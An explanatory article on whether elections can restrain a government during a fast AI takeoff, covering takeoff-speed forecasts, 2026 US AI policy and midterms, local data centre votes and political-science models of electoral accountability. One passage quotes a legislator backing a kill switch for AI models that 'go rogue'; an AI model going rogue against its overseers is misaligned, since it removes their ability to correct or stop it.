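# Can Elections Constrain a Government During a Fast AI Takeoff?

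## What is a fast AI takeoff, and how do elections normally control a government?

A fast AI takeoff is a period of months in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond human ability. None has happened yet, and researchers disagree about whether one will. Democracies usually hold national elections every two to five years, so a takeoff could begin and end between two of them. The government in office would then make decisions with very large and possibly permanent effects before the next scheduled election. The question of whether elections could still constrain that government applies to countries where the party in power can lose a national election. It is most pressing in the United States, where the leading AI companies are.

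### The feedback loop

The idea behind a takeoff dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and robots build more chip factories. The software loop is the fastest. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements made after training take much less. A new chip technology takes many months to reach factories and produce a large stock of chips, and a new factory takes years to build. A takeoff that lasted only months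 would therefore have to come mainly from better software. This is usually called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving AI software, without needing more chips.

Even if AI takes over the research, progress may not keep accelerating, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. It accelerates only if doubling the accumulated research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Davidson and Houlden estimated elsewhere that each doubling of effort brings 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, one doubling of effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as much AI research labour. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 87% of the time, and each later round is shorter still.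 At 0.4, the workforce grows only 1.3 times, and the next round takes about 50% longer.

Davidson and colleagues give roughly even odds that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. Their estimate leaves out regulation, conflict and other ways people might slow it down. They also think the handover from human to AI researchers could take anywhere from months to decades, so a fast takeoff is only one possibility.

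A capability jump is a gain as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3, from 2020, could continue a passage of prose plausibly but often became incoherent. GPT-4, from March 2023, could pass many school and professional exams. In recent years, one such jump has required about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software alone could deliver about four more jumps before it reaches physical limits. At the pace of GPT-3 to GPT-4, four jumps would take eleven years.

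If a company's AI matched its human researchers one January, and each later jump took three months, the length of one training run, the company would make all four jumps by the next January. A US president sworn in at the start would then be only one year into a four-year term. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how the electoral calendar could become a problem.

### Who controls the leading AI projects

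In December 2026 the leading AI projects, those with the most capable systems, belong to private US companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal object on democratic grounds that the choice to build AI that matches people at every mental task lies with "a few people at very few companies". They add that companies which invite public input still decide what the public may have a say on. Voters cannot dismiss a company's board and can influence these projects only through the government, so their influence depends largely on how much control the government has over the projects.

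The US government has little formal control over AI developers. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary arrangement. Officials develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence.

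The administration and the main companies agreed on the details of the framework at the White House in August, and the administration decided not to publish them, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). According to press accounts, the framework would limit how even a company's own staff could use a model during the government's review. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington non-profit, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the text. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned".

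Voluntary terms can also constrain companies more than their wording suggests. In late June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against releasing the model without prior approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. If that account is right, the government could already hold back a leading model without a licensing law.

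In the autumn, the administration still publicly favoured partnership with industry. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several tech companies signed an accord under which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

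Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal work on AI, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026), as well as Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and its stated purpose is to keep the United States in the lead. It puts the coordination of AI policy close to the president and under an intelligence official, though it does not turn the companies into a state programme.

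### Public stakes and nationalisation

Owning shares in AI companies would give the government a stronger hold over them. In early June 2026 Trump said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution", as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). The government already held shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing firms, including 9.9% of Intel, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

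By July, OpenAI had raised the idea of giving the government a 5% stake in the company. The talks were very preliminary. A source quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* said that no such talks had taken place with Anthropic. Even a small stake could change how a government behaves. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would then have a financial interest in the decision.

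Some people want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, on Schneier on Security, argues on economic grounds that if investors conclude the companies cannot earn a growing return, the state should take over their products and run them as public agencies.

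Adam Thierer opposes all of this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts equity stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalisation, and argues that any version would have officials choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, a choice he thinks is better left to competition. He also sees a danger to free speech, and would address worries about AI through broad taxes and general regulation.

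Nationalisation would strengthen electoral control in one way and weaken it in another. It would place the leading AI project under people whom voters can remove, but it would also give the party in office direct command of the most capable AI systems before the next vote.

### The decisions at issue

A government with even partial control of the leading AI project could face several decisions within a few months. It would have to decide how far to deploy AI in the armed forces and the police. Defense One has reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans an "Autonomous Warfare Command". The government would also have to decide whether to race ahead or pause, whether to share access to the strongest systems with allies, rival firms and the public, and whether to sign agreements with other states. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI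 incidents, but Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump as seeing little reason to cooperate further while America leads.

AI policy can drift away from public opinion. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Within two weeks, Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology. The poll doesn't measure how many people would change their vote over AI, but elections normally give voters a way to settle this sort of disagreement.

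### Sanctioning and selection

Electoral accountability is the control voters have over a government because they can remove it at an election. Political scientists explain this control in two ways. In sanctioning, voters remove a government to punish it for what it did, and the prospect of punishment gives it a reason to behave beforehand. In selection, voters choose better or more trusted leaders.

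The economist Robert Barro set out the logic of sanctioning in *The Control of Politicians* (1973). He assumed that office-holders value staying in office and have private interests that differ from the public's. An incumbent, the person or party now in office, can gain by serving those private interests today but risks losing the benefits of later terms. The hope of re-election therefore restrains the incumbent, except in a term the incumbent knows is the last.

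In *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986), the political scientist John Ferejohn added that voters cannot watch a government at work. They see only results, which depend on both effort and luck, while the government learns how favourable conditions are before it decides how hard to try. In Ferejohn's model, voters set a standard in advance and re-elect any government that meets it. If the standard is too low, the government can meet it with little effort, and if it is too high, a government facing bad conditions stops trying because it knows it will lose anyway. Even the best standard leaves the government some room to shirk. Voters also have to judge results for the country as a whole, because if they care only about their own share, the government can play one group off against another.

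James Fearon, another political scientist, doubted that voters mainly think in terms of punishment. In Ferejohn's model all politicians are alike, so voters lose nothing by carrying out their threat to remove the incumbent. Real candidates differ in competence and in how closely their aims match those of the voters, so Fearon argued in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) that voters have good reason to ask only who will govern better from now on. They still consider past conduct, but as evidence of what sort of leader the incumbent is. Voters who disapprove of what the government did will re-elect it if they like the opposition even less, and the government can foresee this. As evidence, Fearon pointed to the popularity of term limits, which make little sense for voters who rely on the threat of removal.

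Sanctioning and selection act at different times, which matters during a takeoff. Sanctioning could restrain a government between elections because the government expects voters to judge it at the next one. The more it values another term, the stronger this restraint is. Selection happens only when people vote. It could help before a takeoff if voters saw one coming and chose leaders they would trust to handle it, or afterwards if important decisions were still open.

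For sanctioning to work as a check on policy, five conditions have to hold:

1. The vote comes in time. What counts is the delay to correction, the time from a government's decision to the moment when a vote against it can change that decision. It includes the wait between election day and the new government's first day in office.
2. Voters know what the government did. They can manage without seeing its effort, as in Ferejohn's model, but they have to see results and be able to connect them with the government. Classified tests and unpublished agreements make that harder.
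3. The contest is fair. The opposition can campaign, people can vote freely and officials count the votes honestly. Otherwise a government can misbehave and still expect to win.
4. The loser leaves. A government that could stay in office after a defeat would have little to fear from one.
5. The successor can change course. Losing office is punishment enough for politicians who mainly want office. Those who care more about their policy have less reason to fear defeat if the policy will outlast them, as it would after lock-in, a state of affairs that later governments can no longer change in practice.

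## How many elections would fall within a takeoff, and how soon do they take effect?

Whether a vote comes in time depends on how long the takeoff lasts, when it starts and how soon the winners can act. Estimates of a takeoff's length come from models of AI research, and many of the inputs are guesses.

### Forecasts of takeoff speed

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model what happens once AI can do all AI research. They assume that a company could then replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would multiply its research labour by 900. They also hold the number of chips fixed, so all further progress comes from AI repeatedly improving AI software.

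The results depend mainly on three uncertain quantities:

- The initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software would improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Part of their evidence is a survey in which five AI researchers estimated the effect on AI progress as a whole at between 2 and 20 times.
- Whether progress then accelerates. They give this a probability of about 60%.
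- How far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They assume room for 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, and describe this as the most uncertain of their estimates.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. Software improvements alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year in about 60% of the simulations, and within four months in about 40%. They produced at least ten years of progress within one year in about 20%, and within four months in about 10%. For comparison, OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2, an early language model, to ChatGPT, and another three to get to its reasoning model o3.

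A rough calculation shows why these results are possible even without acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power. Software alone would therefore need six years at its usual pace to match three years of overall progress. At eight times that pace, it would need nine months.

The simulations leave out growth in the number of chips, which would make the takeoff faster. They also leave out pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks, which would make it slower. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

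The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures a longer period. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the time from when AI can do all of a leading company's coding, which may be well before it can do all the research, to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this period would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than three.

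Lifland's figures are partly judgement. With his inputs, the model gave 26% and 43%. He raised these because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. He also thought that companies with plenty of AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power.

The same model shows how a takeoff could be slow. Once AI writes all the code, the main constraint is computing power for experiments, and faster coding helps less and less. Progress then depends on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's research taste improves, the takeoff stalls until the company gets more chips. Training also adds delay, because a company often has to train a new model before it benefits fully from better software. This makes takeoffs of a few months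 less likely. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model with retraining and reached the same broad conclusion.

AI has already begun to speed up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the pace of AI improvements at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely for this reason, as Irwin, Hashim and Ford report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026). That is much less than the eightfold speed-up in the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, but their range applies only once AI does all the research.

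### The case for a slower pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.

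If they are right, elections could keep up with many of AI's effects. Hospitals, schools and courts would take years to reorganise around AI, and voters would have several chances to judge the results. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, finds the slowness of institutions more worrying because she argues that AI could change faster than they can respond.

The disagreement matters most for decisions that don't depend on wide adoption. A government that directed the leading AI project could give its newest system to an intelligence agency while most businesses were still using older ones. This would require the cooperation of far fewer people than changing the whole economy would. Government agencies can also be slow to adopt technology, so this might not happen quickly. Still, even if everyday life changed slowly, the balance of power between the government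 and its opponents could change faster.

### The chance of an election during a takeoff

Suppose a takeoff lasts nine months and is equally likely to start on any date. The United States elects a president every 48 months. The takeoff includes a presidential election only if it starts in the nine months before one, so the probability is 9/48, or 19%. Congressional elections come every 24 months, so the probability that the takeoff includes one is 9/24, or 38%. Half of congressional elections are midterms, in which voters can replace much of Congress but not the president.

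A new president takes office about two and a half months after the election, on 20 January, and a new Congress after two months, on 3 January. The probability that a nine-month takeoff includes both an election and the winners taking office is therefore 6.5/48, or 14%, for a president and 7/24, or 29%, for Congress. In general, the probability is the length of the takeoff minus the handover period, all divided by the time between elections and capped at 100%.

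Parliamentary systems often have longer terms but faster handovers. In Britain, a parliament can last up to five years, and a new prime minister can take office the day after the vote. If every parliament ran for the full five years, a nine-month takeoff would have a 9/60, or 15%, chance of including an election and a handover. That is almost the same as the chance of a new US president taking office. Parliaments often end early, which raises the probability, but the government usually chooses the date and can pick one that suits it.

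| Length of takeoff | Presidential election | Winner in office | Congressional election | Winners in office | Five-year parliament, next-day handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8% | 3% | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| 9 months | 19% | 14% | 38% | 29% | 15% |
| 1 year | 25% | 20% | 50% | 42% | 20% |
| 3 years | 75% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The length of the takeoff therefore matters a lot. A three-year takeoff would always include at least one congressional election, and half the time two. A new president would probably take office before it ended. Lifland forecasts a 40% chance that the takeoff will last at least that long, though he measures it from the automation of coding.

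If a new president took office during a nine-month takeoff, most of it would usually be over by then. The inauguration could fall anywhere from two and a half months after the start to the final day, leaving just over three months on average. A lot could still happen in those months if progress was accelerating, but the previous government would already have made the early decisions about who could use the strongest systems and for what.

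Correcting a decision through elections can take much longer than the takeoff itself. If a decision is made on a random date, the average wait is 24 months for a presidential election, plus two and a half months for the handover. The average wait for a new Congress is 14 months, and it would still have to pass a law.

The actual chance of an election during a takeoff depends on when the takeoff starts, which the long-run average treats as random. The next US general election for president and Congress is on 7 November 2028, so any nine-month takeoff that began between December 2026 and the end of January 2028 would end before it. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 and a nine-month takeoff begins then, no federal general election would fall within it.

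A government that controlled the leading AI project could also delay a risky step until after an election and then have years before the next one. Competition limits this, because a rival company or country might go ahead in the meantime.

### The midterms of November 2026

The midterms of 3 November 2026 gave voters an early chance to react to President Trump's AI policy. They came five months after his executive order on testing advanced AI and five weeks after his voluntary accord with the technology companies.

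Trump's Republican Party, which had held the Senate by 53 seats to 47, lost heavily. *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) lists Democratic gains in Maine, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas, with two more seats undecided the next morning. Democrats ended up with 56 Senate seats, according to *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (ABC News, 2026). By 2 December they had at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). Three House races were still open, pending a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana.

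Few people said they were voting on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll before the election, fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the most important problem facing the country. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites both polls but argues that AI still mattered because it fed into worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. Campaigns seem to have agreed, since technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics Democrats spent advertising money on, just ahead of crime.

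The issue looks much bigger in exit polls, which survey people who have just voted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. The two sets of results are compatible, because someone who chooses a candidate mainly because of prices can also dislike data centres, especially if they blame data centres for higher electricity bills.

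Large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. This pattern fits James Fearon's account of selection.

The economy probably hurt Trump's party more. In its exit polls, CBS News (2026) found that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats for the House, as did those whose finances had worsened in the past two years. ABC News also lists anger about the war with Iran and concern over corruption. A government that loses for so many reasons can't easily tell which of its policies voters wanted to punish.

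Some evidence also suggests that running against data centres did not help candidates. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Its explanation is that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats found it hard to stand out. Democrats may also have used the issue more where they expected a difficult race. The comparison can't separate these explanations from the effect of the adverts themselves.

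### Money from both sides of the AI debate

Much of the AI money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, started with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By October it had reported a quarter with no new donations, and groups that favour AI safety rules had become a major source of funding, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

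Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races through affiliated super PACs. Most of their television and online adverts avoided the subject of AI (Curi, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, 2026), so voters who saw them would often have learned nothing about what the donors wanted. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI, was the largest donor of the midterms at more than $400 million, though his spending also reflected his wider political interests.

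Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. This does not prove that such spending is ineffective, because Republicans did badly almost everywhere in that election.

A few candidates campaigned on the decisions that would matter in a takeoff. Abdul El-Sayed, who won the Senate race in Michigan, had called AI the most important issue of the election. He wanted a new cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. But most of the public debate was about buildings, electricity and prices, and voters expressed much clearer views on data centres than on who should control the leading AI projects.

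### From the vote to federal policy

The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, two months after the vote. Until then the old Congress can still pass laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that, before the election, some Democrats feared Republicans would use these weeks to push through their own AI law.

The first of those two months brought several advances in AI:

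- On 18 November, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported.
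- On 24 November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints.
- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that one of the company's internal models had found the argument.

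This shows how much AI can do between an election and the first day of the new Congress, though none of it amounts to a takeoff.

From January, an AI bill has to pass both chambers. It needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a final vote, so the 56 Democrats need at least four Republicans. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Some parts of a signed law may depend on detailed rules. Agencies usually have to publish a draft of those rules and consider comments, which can take a year or more. Congress can shorten this by writing precise duties into the law.

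Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the day after the vote, expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027. He thinks it would include mandatory testing and require government approval for the most powerful models. That would go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He reasons that Democrats will have less need to compromise because of their large majorities, and that Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after their defeat.

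The new majority may find it harder to agree than Hashim expects. Two days later Irwin, Hashim and Ford warned that Democrats had won with many kinds of candidates and little consensus, and would probably split over AI. The party also has other priorities. ABC News reports that its agenda for the first 100 days includes votes to reverse cuts to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and to restore tax credits for health insurance.

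The veto is the larger obstacle. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. In September, when leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and federal legislation, he denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (2026).

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, even if they won all three undecided House races, 28 House Republicans. Losing badly might loosen Republican party discipline, but 11 senators is far more than the four needed to overcome a filibuster.

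Hashim gives several reasons why Trump might sign. Trump could blame the defeat on his advisers and replace them. AI companies might soften their opposition to regulation to avoid upsetting Congress and to prepare for a possible Democratic president. Public concern is also growing. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, adds that AI is one of the few policy areas with support from both parties. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue".

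Congress could make AI rules harder for Trump to veto by attaching them to a spending bill he needs. A strong law is therefore possible in early 2027, but Trump would almost certainly have to agree to a change in his own policy.

Trump's testing order of 2 June 2026 shows how long a correction can take. The first national election falls five months after the order, and the new Congress takes office two months later. If Congress passed a law to correct the order at the end of March, almost ten months would have gone by. If Trump vetoed the bill and Congress failed to override him, opponents would have to wait for the next president, who takes office on 20 January 2029. That president could revoke the order on the first day, but this would be more than two and a half years after it was issued, and revoking it might not undo what had happened in the meantime.

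A nine-month takeoff that began on election day in 2026 would end in early August 2027. On Hashim's optimistic schedule, a law would be signed at the end of March, which would leave it four months to make a difference. A law that needed a year of rule-making would take effect only after the takeoff had ended.

An election can have some effects before a law passes. Technology shares fell in the week of the vote because investors feared slower construction of data centres, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford. From January, Democrats will also chair congressional committees, which can demand documents and testimony without the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas technology executives would receive, as Stanciuc reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). The committees could ask for the unpublished terms of the government's testing framework.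 The administration could resist, and a court fight over documents might outlast a short takeoff.

### Why local votes can take effect sooner

On the same day as the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They favoured restriction in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), though Reason counts two exceptions. In some cases, voters favoured restriction by rejecting measures to support or permit data centres.

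Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and voters in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centres outright. A measure in Wisconsin requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

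These votes can take effect faster than a congressional election because voters decide the policy directly, without electing representatives and waiting for them to agree on a law. Local governments also control much of what a developer needs, such as planning permission, and the president has no veto over a town's zoning rules. Data centres are easy to stop before construction because they need a particular piece of land. But an AI company needs no local permit to use a new model for its own research, and the public may not hear about it for months.

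State governments can add to this pressure. Democrats who had taken hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning to investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. This was a forecast, and developers could move some projects to places that would allow them.

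Local votes have a narrower reach than one might infer from these numbers. Some of the measures were only advisory, including several of the seven in Illinois. A ban on new buildings also leaves existing data centres running, and a software intelligence explosion would use those. Davidson and Houlden's simulations assume no new computing power, and most of them still produce three years of AI progress in one year.

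Restrictions on building data centres could matter more before a takeoff. If more computing power accounts for half of recent AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a long shortage of data centres would delay automated AI research. That could push the start of a takeoff closer to the 2028 election, or past it. The restrictions would have this effect only if they covered enough of the planned capacity and companies could not build it elsewhere.

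## Does the prospect of a later election restrain a government now?

The prospect of being punished by voters can restrain a government before an election, so elections could still have some influence during a takeoff that fell entirely between two of them. How much depends on what the government would gain from misconduct and what it would expect to lose at the polls.

### A condition for restraint

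In Barro's account of sanctioning, office-holders give up private gain this term, such as favours from contractors they could overpay, if they value it less than another term, which they discount because it comes later.

In Barro's model, good behaviour guarantees re-election and bad behaviour guarantees defeat. Real elections are less certain. The condition below allows for this. It is a simplified illustration in the spirit of Barro and Ferejohn, and neither of them used it in this form. A government holds back from misconduct if

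d^m × q × (p1 − p0) × V ≥ G

- d is the monthly discount factor, the share of a benefit's value that remains if it comes a month later.
- m is the number of months until the vote.
- q is the probability that the vote goes ahead, is fair and decides who governs.
- p1 is the government's chance of re-election if it behaves, and p0 is its chance if it does not. The difference is what misconduct costs it at the polls.
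- V is the value of another term to the government.
- G is the government's gain from misconduct, which here means anything that voters would want to punish.

Suppose that d is 0.98, the vote is 18 months away and will certainly be fair, misconduct would lower the chance of re-election by 30 percentage points, and another term is worth 100. The left side is then 0.695 × 1 × 0.3 × 100, or about 21. The government would give up a gain of 15 to protect its chances, but not a gain of 40.

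| Case | Expected loss from misconduct | Gain from misconduct | Does the government hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 21 | 15 | Yes |
| Half the chance of a fair and binding vote | 10 | 15 | No |
| Larger gain | 21 | 40 | No |
| Vote 40 months away | 13 | 15 | No |
| Misconduct costs only 10 points at the polls | 7 | 15 | No |
| Next term and gain both worth twice as much | 42 | 30 | Yes |

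With the other starting figures, a vote deters a government from pursuing a gain of 15 only if the vote is at most 34 months away. A government with a four-year term would therefore have no electoral reason to hold back in its first 14 months.

Barro also worked out how much private gain voters have to tolerate. If they set too strict a limit, the office-holder does better by taking the maximum and leaving office. When a politician would earn the same salary outside office, the share of the maximum that voters have to tolerate is 1 − d^m, where m is now the length of a term in months. At a monthly discount factor of 0.98, this is 38% with two-year terms and 62% with four-year terms.

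Cipullo and Klarin (2025) found that when US states lengthened their governors' terms from two years to four, state spending and revenue fell by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, mainly in states where the governor expected the next election to be hard to win. Barro's reasoning implies that governors with longer terms would instead spend more than voters wanted. One possible reason for the fall is that governors who are always close to an election spend more to win votes. A nearer election puts more pressure on a government to please voters in the short run, which does not always serve them best.

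### How a takeoff would change the calculation

A takeoff would probably raise G the most. A government that directed the leading AI project could gain military, economic and political advantages far larger than those Barro had in mind. Lock-in would add to the gain by making it last beyond an election defeat. If a benefit worth 15 in one four-year term continued for two more terms after a defeat, it would be worth about 23 today at the same discount rate, more than the expected loss of 21.

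A fast AI takeoff could raise or lower the value of another term. Barro noted that electoral control works better when politicians expect their office to become more rewarding. If the biggest decisions about AI still lay ahead, the next term could be the most valuable in a country's history, and leaders would have a strong reason to protect their chances of winning it. But the next term would be worth much less if the government could settle those decisions before the vote.

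Ferejohn found that voters have less control in a two-party system, because a party that loses can expect to return when its only rival fails. A takeoff could remove that expectation if the party in office at the end could entrench itself. Losing would then be much worse. That would restrain the government more if the only way to win was to satisfy voters, but it would also give the government more reason to look for other ways to win.

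Ferejohn's analysis contained an error. In his solution, voters hold the government to the same standard in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on the original article, showed that voters can get more effort early on if they relax their standards over time, because the prospect of easier terms later makes office more worth keeping. This depends on there being later terms that politicians value, which a takeoff would make harder to predict.

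Misconduct would probably lose a government fewer votes during a takeoff, because much of what it did with AI could be secret, and economic growth might win over voters who disapproved. A government that is already certain to win or lose also has little electoral reason to avoid misconduct, because losing some votes would not change the result.

Politicians might also discount the future more heavily if they expected the world to be very different in 18 months. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the expected loss in the example falls from 21 to 12, so the vote no longer deters an action that gains the government 15. Finally, a security emergency or a leader's refusal to accept defeat could lower q.

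Most of these changes weaken restraint. The clearest exception is a more valuable next term, but it helps only if its value grows at least as fast as the gain from misconduct, after allowing for the other changes.

### Evidence from politicians who cannot run again

Term limits can be used to test whether the prospect of an election changes how politicians behave. Politicians in their last permitted term have the same powers as those who can run again, but face no further election of their own.

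Besley and Case used this approach for US governors from 1950 to 1986 in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices*. They compared policy in the same state when its governor could and could not run again, allowing for changes that affected all states in a given year. Taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who could not run again. Minimum wages and rules on compensation for injured workers also differed. But when they extended the data to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect on taxes and spending had gradually disappeared.

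Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) offered an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. A governor in a second and final term cannot seek re-election, but has already been re-elected once and has four years of experience. The weaker incentive to perform and the greater competence could cancel out. To separate the two effects, Alt and colleagues used data from 1950 to 2000 on 14 states that replaced a one-term limit with a two-term limit.

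They first compared first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not. The two groups had equal experience in the job but different incentives. Under those who could run again, spending per person was about 5% lower, taxes were about 4% lower and annual economic growth was about 0.7 percentage points higher. They then compared first-term and second-term governors who could not run again. Under the second-term governors, spending was about 4% lower and taxes were about 3% lower, which suggests that voters had removed some of the less competent governors or that those who were re-elected had learned on the job. As more states allowed a second term, more of the governors in their final term had experience in the job and had won re-election, and the difference that Besley and Case had found faded.

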